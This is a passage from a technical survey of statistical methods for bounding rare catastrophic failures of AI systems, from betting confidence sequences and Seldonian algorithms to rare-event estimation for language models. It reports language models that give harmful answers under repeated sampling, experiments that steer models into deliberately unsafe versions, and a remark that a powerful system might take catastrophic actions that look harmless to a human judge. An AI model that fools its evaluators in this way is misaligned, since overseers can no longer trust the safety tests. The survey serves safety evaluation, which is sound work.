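| Three quarters of the largest | 39.9 | 58.4 | 76.9 |
| Half of the largest | 59.9 | 73.8 | 87.6 |
| Capital spread evenly over all stakes | 45.1 | 68.5 | 88.5 |
| Exact binomial test | 30.0 | 47.4 | 63.0 |

The exact binomial test needs fewer episodes in every column, but the tester has to choose the column before starting. With any of the cautious stakes, the tester keeps testing until the capital reaches 20.

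Betting less than the largest stake makes it much less likely that a good system fails the test. With the all-in stake, a system with p = 10⁻⁸ has a 26% chance of causing a catastrophe before it passes. With half or three quarters of that stake, its capital grows in the long run, so it is certain to pass eventually. A system with p = 10⁻⁷ or more has at most a 5% chance of ever passing.

The best stake depends on the unknown p. In 1956 John Kelly, an information theorist, proposed maximizing the expected logarithm of the capital. If the gambler knew that p was 10⁻⁸, Kelly's rule would set the stake at 90% of its maximum, and the capital would reach 20 after about 44.7 million episodes on average.

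### Ordinary and catastrophic losses in one bet

Betting has a further advantage when ordinary episodes also have losses. With the largest stake, the factor for one episode simplifies to (B − X)/(B − m). If ordinary losses are tiny compared with B, the logarithm of the capital after n catastrophe-free episodes is almost exactly n(m − average loss)/B. The gambler has refuted m once it exceeds the average loss by

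B ln(1/δ)/n.

With the all-in bet, 30 million episodes with an average loss of 0.3 and no catastrophe show that the whole risk is below 0.4. The kl bound gives 0.62 for the same sample unless the tester splits the loss into an ordinary part and a catastrophe part, which the all-in bet doesn't require.

### The standard strategy and its simulations

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas designed their default strategy for losses in general. It divides the capital between a gambler who bets that the risk is above m and one who bets that it is below, so each has to reach 2/δ, or 40. For losses rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, both stake

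√(2 ln(2/δ)/(n × estimated variance)),

with a cap at half or three quarters of the largest allowed stake. The variance estimate uses only earlier losses and starts at 1/4, the highest possible value.

When a sample contains no failures, the estimated variance falls quickly, and the stake reaches a cap of one half after about 1.4% of the episodes. The worked example then requires about 74 million episodes, or 60 million if the tester wants only an upper limit and puts all the capital on one gambler.

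The same work gives a simpler interval, the predictable empirical Bernstein interval. It uses an exponential capital process whose variance term compares each loss with the average of the losses before it. Its limits come from a formula, while the betting limits require a numerical search over m. For large n, its margin approaches σ√(2 ln(2/δ)/n), the same as Bernstein's inequality gives when the variance is known. At 95% confidence, it then needs 1.92 times as many cases as the normal approximation for the same margin, compared with 2.28 times for Maurer and Pontil's bound. After a failure-free sample, the predictable interval gives almost the same limit as the default betting strategy.

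In the simulations with fair coin flips as losses, the betting intervals were about as wide as the Hoeffding and predictable empirical Bernstein intervals. They were clearly narrower than both when the losses clustered around 0.25 with a standard deviation of about 0.07. Betting intervals can be asymmetric, which helps with skewed losses.

*Li, Li, and Dai's Contribution to the Discussion* (2023) repeated the comparison on the same clustered distribution with up to 10,000 observations. The betting limits were tighter than the predictable empirical Bernstein limits up to about 3,000 observations and similar after that. Neither simulation included a rare large loss. On the clustered distribution, a loss near the top of the range practically never happens, and the range is only about fifteen standard deviations wide, compared with 10,000 in the worked example.

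### Two rival methods

*Near-Optimal Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Variables* (Kuchibhotla and Zheng, 2020) refines the exponential-moment method. To bound the probability that a sum exceeds a threshold, Chernoff's method uses an exponential that is at least 1 above the threshold and positive below it. Vidmantas Bentkus had shown that a squared function, which is zero far below the threshold, gives a tighter bound. Kuchibhotla and Zheng turn his inequality into a confidence sequence, which needed about half as many samples as earlier ones in their experiments.

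Bentkus's bound on the failure probability is at most e²/2, or about 3.7, times the best bound provable from only the variance and a one-sided limit on the deviations. For given values of these two, the worst case is a variable with two possible values. With the worked example's variance of 10,000 and risk of 0.01, the worst case for a safety claim is a loss of 1,000,000 with probability 10⁻⁸ and 0 otherwise. This is exactly the catastrophe loss, so little room for improvement remains. Like Bernstein's inequality, the bound requires a known variance. Kuchibhotla and Zheng replace the variance with an upper limit computed from the data, and that limit depends on B.

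Norbert Gaffke's interval, published in 2005, uses random weights instead of a betting game. The tester assigns a weight to each of the n observed losses and to one imaginary loss of B. The weights are positive and add up to 1, and all such combinations are equally likely. The upper limit is the value that the weighted average exceeds with probability δ, with the observed losses held fixed.

When a sample of the catastrophe loss contains no failures, only the imaginary loss contributes to the average. Its weight exceeds w with probability (1 − w)ⁿ, and setting this equal to δ gives B(1 − δ^(1/n)), the same failure-free limit as before. For losses that are either 0 or B, Gaffke's interval reproduces the exact binomial limits after any number of catastrophes. When ordinary losses average 0.3, it gives an upper bound on the risk below 0.4 after 30 million catastrophe-free episodes, as the all-in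 bet does. Gaffke's interval thus has the strengths of both the exact and the betting methods when the test cases are independent and the sample size is fixed in advance.

Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2026), in *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data*, describe it as the narrowest finite-sample interval in practice before their own. They point out that it can fail when the cases depend on each other, a dependence that betting allows.

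### Gaussian-efficient betting

Earlier betting intervals stay wider than the normal approximation however large the sample becomes. In August 2026, Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas published a betting strategy that removes this gap. It treats the sum of the losses as normally distributed and calculates, at each moment, the probability that the best possible test will reject m at the end. It then chooses the stakes so that the capital follows this probability. The guarantee holds for any losses in the range because the normal distribution is used only to choose the stakes.

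In tests on nine distributions at 99% confidence, the method's average width with a million cases was within 0.81% of the normal benchmark on all nine. A second version, which draws a random number at the end that can lower the capital needed to reject, was within 0.11%. The random draw is hard to defend in a safety test. Before the first episode, the gambler's capital is 1 and the capital needed to reject at 95% confidence is 40 times a random number between 0 and 1, so about one time in 40 the tester could declare any system safe without running it.

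The rarest event in these experiments had a probability of 10%. Even at that probability, Gaffke's interval was often narrower than the randomized version when the sample was small.

For the catastrophe loss, a million episodes are far too few to get near the normal benchmark. That benchmark gives an upper limit with a margin of about 0.16, but 99 times in 100 the sample contains no catastrophe, and no valid method can then report a margin below 3.0. The normal approximation becomes realistic when the sample contains many catastrophes, and observing a hundred would take about ten billion episodes.

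The strategy also lowers the stake as the capital nears its target, which protects the gains when the remaining losses vary in the usual way. If the sample contains no failures, lowering the stake only slows the test, because betting the largest stake throughout reaches the target fastest.

### How near to optimal betting can get

In October 2026, Orabona (2026), in *Optimal Priors for Betting Tests with Bounded Payoffs*, studied gamblers who spread their capital over many stakes, and asked how best to divide it. The answer is a formula for the average number of cases needed to refute m. For a good division of the capital, it is approximately

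(ln(1/δ) + ln ln(1/β))/g,

where β is the size of the best stake, with losses rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and g is the average growth of the logarithm of the capital at that stake. The second logarithm is the price of not knowing the best stake in advance, and it counts as zero unless β is small. The formula becomes exact as δ shrinks towards zero, and Orabona proves that no valid test can uniformly improve on this cost for risks close to m.

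An even division can need arbitrarily many times more cases than this when the best stake is close to zero. That happens when the true risk is below m by an amount that is small compared with how much the losses vary. For a rare catastrophe, the best stake is near zero only if the system barely meets the standard. With p = 10⁻⁸ and m = 0.1, the best stake is 90% of the largest, and the formula gives 44.7 million episodes for an even division, the same as for Kelly's rule. At an ordinary confidence level, an even division still needs noticeably more episodes, as the table showed. A system that never fails needs 45.1 million instead of 30 million.

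Orabona also reports an earlier result from 2023, in which Shekhar and Ramdas gave a lower limit on how many samples any confidence sequence needs to shrink to a given width, and showed how close betting comes to it. Their result on betting requires losses that stay strictly inside the range. The catastrophe loss takes only the two extreme values, so to apply the result the tester would have to assume a slightly wider range than the real one.

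### Without a known range

Betting methods need B to cap the stake. *Gaussian-efficient nonasymptotic confidence sets for unbounded means* (Ramdas and Martinez-Taboada, October 2026) replaces B with a known tail norm or a known bound on a moment of order higher than two. For sub-Gaussian losses, the usual exponential-moment interval has a width proportional to the assumed norm, even if the losses vary much less. The main term in the new interval's width depends on the observed variance instead, and the norm appears only in terms that shrink faster. With 1,000 cases, the new interval was about 0.77 times as wide as the usual one when the true standard deviation was half the assumed norm, and about 0.63 times as wide when it was a quarter. It was slightly wider than the usual one when the standard deviation equaled the norm.

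This helps when the tester has a valid but loose upper bound on the norm. For the catastrophe loss in the worked example, the smallest valid norm is about 165,000, while the standard deviation is 100. With the best fixed stake, their simplest interval needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ episodes for a margin of 0.1. The usual sub-Gaussian bound needs 1.6 × 10¹³, about 800 times as many, but 2 × 10¹⁰ is still several hundred times the failure-free limit.

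## 2019–2026: Bounding the probability of catastrophe separately from ordinary loss

The bounds so far average ordinary losses and catastrophes together, so the tester has to assign a loss B to a catastrophe. Some researchers bound the two separately. The developer looks for the lowest ordinary loss among models whose probability of catastrophe is below a limit α. Ordinary losses have a small range, and a catastrophe is treated as a yes-or-no event, so neither calculation depends on B. In the worked example, the largest catastrophe probability the tester can accept is 10⁻⁷, so α is 10⁻⁷.

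The idea of limiting one kind of error separately from others is older than machine learning. In 1933 Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson designed statistical tests that keep one kind of error below a chosen rate and make the other kind as rare as possible. Operations researchers call a limit on the probability of an event a chance constraint, a term from work by Abraham Charnes and William Cooper in the 1950s. In 2005 Clayton Scott and Robert Nowak extended the Neyman–Pearson approach to classifiers that learn from samples. With this approach, a developer can ask for a screening program that misses as few sick patients as possible while raising false alarms for at most 5% of healthy ones, without deciding how many false alarms a missed case is worth. Paul Christiano's 2016 post *Learning with catastrophes* applied the same approach to AI systems. Christiano scores each learning algorithm separately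 on its probability of catastrophic failure and its total reward if no catastrophe occurs.

### What separation changes in the worked example

Suppose the tester gives each of the two claims a failure probability of 0.025. By Hoeffding's inequality, 185 episodes are enough to bound the ordinary loss to within 0.1. Showing that the catastrophe probability is below 10⁻⁷ takes 37 million episodes without a catastrophe.

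Bounding catastrophes separately therefore does not reduce the need for data on rare events. The best single-average methods, such as the all-in bet, need 30 million episodes. Most of the difference between these methods and the separate bounds comes from dividing δ evenly between the two claims. If the tester instead gives 0.001 to the ordinary loss and 0.049 to catastrophes, the claim about ordinary loss needs 345 episodes and the claim about catastrophes needs 30.2 million.

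A tester can use the same episodes to bound both ordinary loss and the probability of catastrophe. After 37 million episodes, the margin for ordinary losses is 0.0002, and catastrophes add at most 0.0997 to the risk if each has a loss of 1,000,000. Adding the two bounds the whole risk with a margin below 0.1.

With separate bounds, a developer can bound the ordinary loss before collecting the catastrophe data. A developer with 500 candidate models can bound the ordinary loss of each with about 500 episodes, then run the longer catastrophe test only on the best. The catastrophe test can also use a different source of cases, such as one that oversamples dangerous situations.

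A separate limit also makes the accepted risk explicit. With α = 10⁻⁷, a system that handles a billion episodes a year may cause a hundred catastrophes a year. Nobody can work out this number from a combined risk of 0.1 without knowing B.

### Seldonian algorithms

After working on lower limits for new policies in reinforcement learning, Philip Thomas developed a more general scheme with Castro da Silva and other colleagues. In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), they argue that standard machine learning gives users no easy way to rule out harm. A user can add a penalty for harm to the training objective, but choosing the right penalty takes expertise or further data analysis. They propose shifting this burden to the algorithm's designer, and call the resulting algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

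The user supplies a measure g of undesirable behaviour, which is positive when there is too much of it. For a catastrophe limit, g is the catastrophe probability minus α. If D is the data and a(D) the model that the algorithm returns, the algorithm must satisfy

P(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

The algorithm splits the data in two. It uses one part to choose a candidate model that performs well and seems likely to pass a safety test. It uses the other part to calculate an upper confidence limit on g for that candidate. If the limit is zero or less, the algorithm returns the candidate; otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". As with Langford's test set, the algorithm chooses the candidate before the test, so the limit needs no correction for the number of models it considered.

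The guarantee covers the whole procedure, not each model it returns. If every candidate is dangerous, the algorithm may still return a model up to 5% of the time, and every model it returns will be dangerous. A developer who responds to "No Solution Found" by training and testing another candidate weakens the guarantee unless they divide δ among the attempts. Vincent and colleagues point out that some earlier methods for picking the least risky robot controller left out such a correction.

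#### The choice of safety test

Thomas and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality or Student's t-test in the safety test, and neither suits a rare catastrophe. Hoeffding's inequality still requires 1.5 × 10¹⁴ episodes, because bounding the catastrophe separately only rescales its loss.

The t-test has the opposite problem, because it passes any candidate whose sample contains no catastrophe. A system with a catastrophe probability of 10⁻⁶, ten times the limit, would pass a t-test on 1,000 episodes 99.9% of the time. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms "quasi-Seldonian" if they rely on reasonable but false assumptions, such as that the sample average is normally distributed. Using the exact binomial confidence limit makes the safety test valid, but a candidate then needs the usual 30 million failure-free episodes to pass.

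#### The experiments

The harms in their experiments are common enough to measure. One task was to predict the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the average errors for the two groups within 0.05 of each other, with approximately 95% probability. A related experiment tested five definitions of fairness over 250 trials. The Seldonian algorithms reliably enforced all five, while two existing methods designed for fairness each violated at least one.

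The other main experiment used a simulator of human metabolism. The algorithm had to improve a rule that tells a person with type 1 diabetes how much insulin to inject before a meal, without making dangerously low blood sugar more common. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm often proposed rules that made it more common, even though its objective penalized low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found improvements with one to five months of simulated data. A few months of data are enough because low blood sugar is frequent, but they would contain almost no information about an event with a daily probability of 10⁻⁷.

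### Constrained learning

Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, asked how much more data a learner needs when it must meet requirements as well as achieve low loss. Each requirement limits the average of some loss and may have its own source of data, so a catastrophe requirement could use data from staged situations. Their basic learner considers only the models that meet every limit on the sample and picks the one with the lowest average loss on the sample.

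For bounded losses and a class with VC dimension d, their theorem gives a sufficient number of samples from each source,

C(d + ln(1/δ))/ε²,

where C is a fixed constant. The learner's ordinary loss is then within ε of the best permitted model's, with probability at least 1 − δ. Learning without requirements takes a sample of the same order, so Chamon and Ribeiro conclude that constrained learning is as hard as ordinary learning and no harder.

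This conclusion depends on using the same ε for the requirements, so the learner may exceed them by up to ε. With ε = 0.1, a model required to cause a catastrophe in at most one episode in ten million may cause catastrophes in 10% of episodes. Reducing ε to 10⁻⁷ multiplies the sample by 10¹². The developer cannot compensate by training to a stricter limit, because 10⁻⁷ − 0.1 is negative. For a class of 500 models, the exact binomial limit with a union bound needs only 92 million failure-free episodes.

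The part of the theorem about ordinary loss does not always hold. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two models in which the better one exactly meets both of its limits. On any sample, it slightly exceeds one limit or the other by chance. The learner therefore always picks the other model, whose loss is twice as high, however large the sample is. This makes the system perform worse but not less safe.

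#### Training with a price on each requirement

Training a neural network under exact constraints is difficult, so Chamon and Ribeiro give each requirement a weight in the training objective. After each round of training, the weight rises if the model exceeds the limit on the sample and falls towards zero if it does not. The final weight measures how much the ordinary loss would fall if the developer relaxed the limit slightly.

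The multiplier on the catastrophe limit lets a developer check the limit against a judgement of how bad a catastrophe would be. Suppose that relaxing the limit from 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁷ would lower the ordinary loss by 0.05. The multiplier is then 0.05/10⁻⁷, or 500,000 units of ordinary loss per catastrophe. A developer who believes that a catastrophe is as bad as 1,000,000 units of ordinary loss should conclude that the limit is too loose. But training can find the right multiplier only if the sample contains catastrophes. Otherwise the multiplier never rises, and the limit appears to be met.

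Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026), in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*, explain that the sample size such methods need depends on how far below the limit on the probability of catastrophe some model can get. For a limit of 10⁻⁷, this gap is at most 10⁻⁷, since a probability cannot be negative. A standard argument bounds the Lagrange multiplier on the constraint by the range of the ordinary loss divided by the gap. If the ordinary loss has range 1, this allows multipliers as large as 10⁷, which is ten times B. The ordinary loss plus the multiplier times the catastrophe indicator can therefore still have a large range.

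Rahimi and colleagues also note that the Lagrange multipliers describe an average over several near-optimal models, so some earlier methods return a random mixture of models. As with PAC-Bayes bounds, a mixture can meet a limit that one of its members violates. Rahimi and colleagues say that earlier guarantees for single models leave an error that no amount of data removes. For some problems, they eliminate this error by letting the class of models grow with the sample size.

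### Adjusting a finished model

A Seldonian algorithm certifies the model it returns, but, as *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes, it cannot regulate a model someone else has already trained. Risk control is meant for such models. The tester takes a finished model with an adjustable setting, such as how readily it hands a case to a human, and looks for settings that keep the expected loss below a chosen level. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that this works regardless of how well the model fits or what distribution the data come from.

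In 2021, Stephen Bates and colleagues introduced one version, called risk-controlling prediction sets. The model gives a set of possible answers instead of one, and a larger set is less likely to miss the truth. The risk can only fall as the sets grow, so the tester can start with the largest sets, shrink them step by step, and stop before the upper confidence limit on the risk exceeds the chosen level. This procedure needs no union bound over the settings.

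*Learn then Test* (2021), by Anastasios Angelopoulos, Bates and others, covers cases where the risk may rise and fall as the setting changes. The tester starts from the hypothesis that each setting is unsafe, tests it against the data, and corrects for the number of hypotheses. With 500 settings and a union bound, the worked example requires 92 million failure-free episodes for each setting. The tester can avoid the correction by fixing an order in advance, testing each setting at the full δ, and stopping at the first one that fails its test. An unsafe setting can then be approved only if the first unsafe one in the order is approved, which happens with probability at most δ. This reduces the requirement to 30 million episodes for each setting, and the tester can replay the same episodes if the setting only determines when the system hands over.

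#### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and others published in 2022, gives a weaker guarantee for less data. Suppose the loss on each of n calibration cases lies between 0 and B and never rises as the setting becomes more cautious. The tester chooses the least cautious setting for which

(n × average loss + B)/(n + 1) ≤ r,

where r is the level the tester can accept. The added B treats the next case as if it were the worst possible. The expected loss on the next case is then at most r.

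The proof compares the real setting with the one the tester would choose if they could also see the next case: the least cautious setting with an average loss of at most r over all n + 1 cases. The next case is exchangeable with the others, so its expected loss at this setting equals the expected average, which is at most r. The real tester uses B in place of the unknown loss, which can only make the choice more cautious, so the expected loss at the real setting is also at most r.

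The correction B/(n + 1) is proportional to B. In the worked example, a failure-free sample must satisfy 1,000,000/(n + 1) ≤ 0.1, so the tester needs about ten million episodes. That is a third of the number required by the failure-free limit at 95% confidence.

But the guarantee is an average over calibration samples. Suppose a setting has a catastrophe probability of 2 × 10⁻⁷, and the only alternative, handing every case to a human, is safe. Ten million episodes pass without a catastrophe 14% of the time, and the tester then deploys a system whose risk is 0.2, twice the acceptable level. The rest of the time the tester chooses the safe alternative, so the average risk is 0.027 and the guarantee holds. This procedure would violate a 5% limit on the probability of approving an unsafe system.

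The table shows the requirements in the worked example when no catastrophe occurs.

| Method | Guarantee | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Safety test with Hoeffding's inequality | p at most 10⁻⁷, 95% confidence | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Safety test with the exact binomial limit | p at most 10⁻⁷, 95% confidence | 3.0 × 10⁷ |
| *Learn then Test*, 500 settings, union bound | p at most 10⁻⁷, 95% confidence | 9.2 × 10⁷ |
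| *Learn then Test*, settings in a fixed order | p at most 10⁻⁷, 95% confidence | 3.0 × 10⁷ |
| Conformal risk control | expected catastrophe cost at most 0.1, on average over samples | 1.0 × 10⁷ |

### Safety constraints for language models

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, applied the Seldonian scheme to language models. People compare pairs of responses, separately for helpfulness and harmfulness, and the developer trains a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model on the harmfulness comparisons. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses with high reward while keeping their average cost, plus an allowance for uncertainty, below a threshold. Finally, the method calculates an upper limit on the average cost from held-out data and returns the model only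 if that limit is low enough.

In 30 trials with a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, and an allowed failure rate of 10%, the method never returned an unsafe model. If the trials were independent, this would put the failure rate below 9.5% at 95% confidence, but they all resampled the same data. Every candidate was safe and passed the safety test, so the trials are evidence that the cautious training works, but they don't show whether the test would reject an unsafe model.

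Chittepu and colleagues also compared their method with Safe RLHF, an earlier method without a safety test, at five increasingly strict thresholds. Their method met all five and Safe RLHF met three. Each result came from a single run.

The guarantee limits the average of a learned score, not the probability of a catastrophe. The average can be well below the threshold even if a few responses are disastrous, and a cost model trained on comparisons may not score a disastrous response in proportion to its harm. The main theorem also assumes that the estimates are normally distributed and that users' prompts do not change after training. Hoeffding's inequality can replace the normality assumption when scores are bounded.

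To bound the catastrophe probability instead, a tester could label each response as catastrophic or not and use the exact binomial limit. Chittepu and colleagues reserved 4,000 samples for the safety test in their threshold experiment. If none of 4,000 responses were catastrophic, the limit at 95% confidence would be about 1 in 1,300, which is about 7,500 times the limit in the worked example.

### Objections to a separate limit

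Someone has to choose the limit and decide what counts as a catastrophe. Chamon and Ribeiro warn that a model trained under constraints is not necessarily safe or fair, and that the policies behind the constraints can be a source of bias. Thomas and colleagues say that their framework does not address harms the user never considered. Christiano's model relies on a judge to recognize catastrophes, but he notes that a powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look inoffensive to a human judge.

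Using a single average does not remove these problems, because someone then has to choose B and decide which events have loss B. Outsiders can at least examine a probability more easily, and regulators already set limits on probabilities, such as 10⁻⁹ per hour for civil aircraft.

A system can meet a limit on the overall probability of catastrophe while putting a small group of users at much higher risk. Suppose one user in 10,000 is in an unusual situation in which the system causes a catastrophe once in 1,000 episodes. The overall probability is 10⁻⁷, so the system meets a limit of 10⁻⁷, but those users face a risk 10,000 times higher. Giving each group its own limit would protect them, if the tester knows which groups matter. Showing that the probability within this group is below 10⁻⁷ takes 30 million episodes from the group. Collecting that many from the ordinary stream would take 300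 billion episodes, so the tester would have to sample the group directly.

Chamon and Ribeiro also allow pointwise requirements, which apply to each case instead of to the average. In one experiment, a small network predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, and about 8% of its predictions changed when the recorded gender was reversed. With a pointwise requirement, the network became insensitive to gender on over 99% of the test set. But their guarantee lets the requirement fail in a share ε of cases. *Everywhere Learning* (2026), which deals specifically with pointwise constraints, likewise defines success as "probably approximately feasible". A catastrophe with probability 10⁻⁸ can fall entirely within that share unless ε is below 10⁻⁸.

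A yes-or-no limit on the probability of catastrophe ignores the size of the loss. A system that causes a loss of 100,000,000 with probability 9 × 10⁻⁸ meets the limit, although catastrophes add 9 to its risk. A system that causes a loss of 1,000,000 with probability 2 × 10⁻⁷ fails, although catastrophes add only 0.2 to its risk. The tester can set stricter limits for worse events, such as 10⁻⁷ for losses of at least 1,000,000 and 10⁻⁹ for losses of at least 100,000,000. If δ is divided evenly between these two limits, verifying the stricter one takes 3.7 billion failure-free episodes, so the required sample again grows in proportion to the largest loss.

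Risk measures from finance can also account for the size of a loss. Vincent and colleagues bound the value at risk, which is the cost that only a chosen share of episodes exceeds, and the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost within that worst share. Their bound on the value at risk does not require a largest possible loss, but it does not reflect how bad the worst episodes are. The conditional value at risk does reflect this, but the tester again has to supply the largest possible loss, B, to bound it without further assumptions about the tail.

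## 2024–2026: Measuring rare failures of language models

A popular language model handles so many requests that even a very rare failure happens regularly. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, put ChatGPT's traffic at over 2.5 billion messages a day. If each message counts as one episode, a system with a catastrophe rate of 10⁻⁷, the limit in the worked example, would cause 250 catastrophes a day. A safety test with 4,000 responses, the number Chittepu and colleagues reserved for theirs, would miss such a failure 99.96% of the time.

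Since 2024, researchers have proposed many ways to measure these failures with fewer samples. A few give a guaranteed limit, which is wrong with probability at most δ. Most give an estimate, which may be close to the true probability but doesn't rule out a much higher one. A tester who wants to call a system safe needs a guaranteed upper limit.

### Asking the same question many times

A language model usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models whose developers had trained them to refuse. When Llama-3.1-8B always took the most probable token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it sampled 10,000 answers to each request,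 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. Qwen2.5-7B's rate was also 1.6% with a single answer per request, and it rose to 64% with 10,000.

Harmful requests are only a small part of real traffic. Suppose one message in 1,000 is a harmful request, the model answers such requests harmfully with an average probability of 10⁻⁴, and no other message leads to harm. The overall probability of harm per message is then 10⁻⁷. A method that can only measure probabilities down to 10⁻⁴ can therefore be useful in the worked example, if the tester knows how common harmful requests are and can rule out failures on all other messages. Oversampling dangerous situations requires the same knowledge.

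### A guaranteed upper limit from direct sampling

The simplest method with a guarantee is to draw prompts independently from a chosen source, check one response to each, and apply the exact binomial bound. *Lumos* (2025), a framework for certifying systems built on language models, describes this procedure, with the example of showing that responses to harm-eliciting prompts are safe with probability at least 0.99. At 95% confidence, this takes 299 prompts without a failure, and showing that the failure probability is at most 10⁻⁷ takes about 30 million.

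ChatGPT receives 30 million messages in about 17 minutes, so a large developer could generate that many responses. Checking them is harder. If an automatic judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000, people must review about 3,000 false alarms, and any real failure the judge misses makes the limit on the failure rate too low.

Nazeri and colleagues applied the exact bound to one prompt at a time, using at most 1,000 generated tokens per test. The upper limits on the probability of a harmful answer ranged from 0.038 to 0.284, and even the lowest is 380,000 times the limit in the worked example. The binomial formula implies that each test included only 11 to 95 responses, so the limits are loose mostly because the samples were small. Larger samples would tighten them, but each limit would still cover only one prompt.

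### A guaranteed lower limit from searching the responses

Nazeri and colleagues' own method gives a lower limit on the probability of harm. The possible responses to a prompt form a tree in which each branch adds one token, with a probability given by the model. They assume that once a partial response is harmful, every continuation is too. The harmful branches found by a search therefore have a total probability no greater than the true probability of harm. This limit holds with certainty because it doesn't depend on a random sample.

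To find harmful branches quickly, Nazeri and colleagues collected 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses from an unrestricted model and calculated the average difference between the target model's internal states on the two groups. The search uses this difference as the harmful direction and favours probable partial responses whose internal states point that way. If the direction is wrong, the search finds less, but the limit is still valid.

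The method showed that Llama-3.2-3B, at one setting, gives a harmful answer to a request for bomb ingredients with probability at least 6 × 10⁻⁷. The model therefore exceeds the 10⁻⁷ limit on this prompt. Direct sampling gave an upper bound of 0.049, about 80,000 times higher. The definition of harm was crude, since it counted any response that contained one of three listed chemicals. For a similar request to Phi-4, the lower bounds never exceeded about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, but a low lower bound isn't evidence of safety.

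The same tree could in principle give an upper limit on the probability of a harmful response. If the search completed harmless responses with a total probability of 99.99999%, harmful ones could have a total probability of at most 10⁻⁷. But there are so many possible long responses, each with a tiny probability, that no search could complete enough of them.

### Sampling from a deliberately unsafe version

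Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of harm by importance sampling. They add a fixed vector to the model's internal state, which makes harmful answers more common, then sample from this unsafe version and use importance weights to correct for its difference from the original. To keep the two versions similar, they can mix the token probabilities of both or switch back to the original after the first few tokens.

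The estimates matched those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴. That probability is 1,000 times the limit in the worked example. Angell and colleagues could check their estimates only against 10,000 direct samples per prompt, which usually contain no failure if the probability is well below 10⁻⁴. The experiment therefore doesn't test their smaller estimates, though they may be right.

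The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many tests is correct, but almost every individual test can still understate the risk. Suppose the original model fails in two ways. The first has probability 10⁻⁶, and the unsafe version often fails this way. The second has probability 10⁻⁴, but the unsafe version fails this way only once in 100,000 responses. In 99% of tests with 1,000 samples from the unsafe version, the second kind of failure never appears and the estimate is about 10⁻⁶, a hundred times too low. In the other 1%, it appears with a weight of 10, and the estimate jumps to about 0.01.

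The tester must therefore assume that the unsafe version fails in the same ways as the original, and often enough to show up in the sample. A guaranteed bound would have to allow for the largest possible weight. Even if each token comes from an even mixture of the two versions, that weight can double with every token, as it can with every step in off-policy evaluation.

The ideal unsafe version is hard to find. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that building it would require knowing, before the first token, the probability that the response will end in failure, which is the number the tester is trying to estimate. Training an unsafe version on examples is also difficult when a failure turns up only once in 1/p responses.

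The wording of a prompt can also greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more likely to produce harmful answers. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was 5 × 10⁻¹², but for one rewording it was 1.5 × 10⁻³, 300 million times higher. An accurate estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor predictor of what will happen when users word the request differently.

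### Copying promising partial responses

Liu and colleagues sample only from the original model, without using the unsafe version. Their method, weighted ensemble sampling, generates many responses in parallel and pauses at regular points to sort the partial responses into groups. It copies partial responses in groups with few members and drops some from crowded groups, while keeping each group's total weight the same. For example, if a group's only partial response has a weight of 0.01 and the method replaces it with ten copies, each copy has a weight of 0.001. The estimated probability of failure is the total weight of the responses that failed. This estimate is unbiased however the method sorts the responses, but poor sorting makes it vary widely between runs.

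In one test, a small model trained on children's stories had a probability of about 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ of continuing a prompt with a toxic story, according to a reference run of about a million samples. One of the better sorting methods gave an average estimate of 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ over 40 runs of 14,336 samples each. The standard deviation between runs was 2.1 × 10⁻⁵, larger than the probability itself. Direct sampling with the same number of samples would have a standard deviation of about 2.9 × 10⁻⁵, so the method needed about half as many samples for the same precision. Random sorting did worse than direct sampling and gave an estimate of zero in 91% of runs.

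Angell and colleagues' method had a standard deviation of 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ in this test, higher than that of direct sampling. Liu and colleagues ran it as a rival to their own method, on a different kind of model, so the result isn't a fair measure of the method in general. The result does suggest that a 10- to 20-fold saving may not carry over from one task to another.

Another experiment tested how well each method could estimate the probability of failures it wasn't set up to find. The researchers set each method up to find very toxic stories, then reused the same samples to estimate the probability of a broader class that included milder ones. The true probability of the broader class was about 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. Angell and colleagues' method gave an estimate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, less than half the true value, because its samples were concentrated on the very toxic stories. The versions of weighted ensemble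 sampling gave estimates within 15% of the true probability.

### Estimates that need no failing example

All of these methods have to produce at least one failure before their estimate can rise above zero. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared them with methods that don't need to. They used models with one to four layers and random prompts, and counted a failure whenever the model's most probable next token was a particular target token. They chose target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and allowed each method about as much computing as 100,000 runs of the model. They used billions of runs to find the true probabilities.

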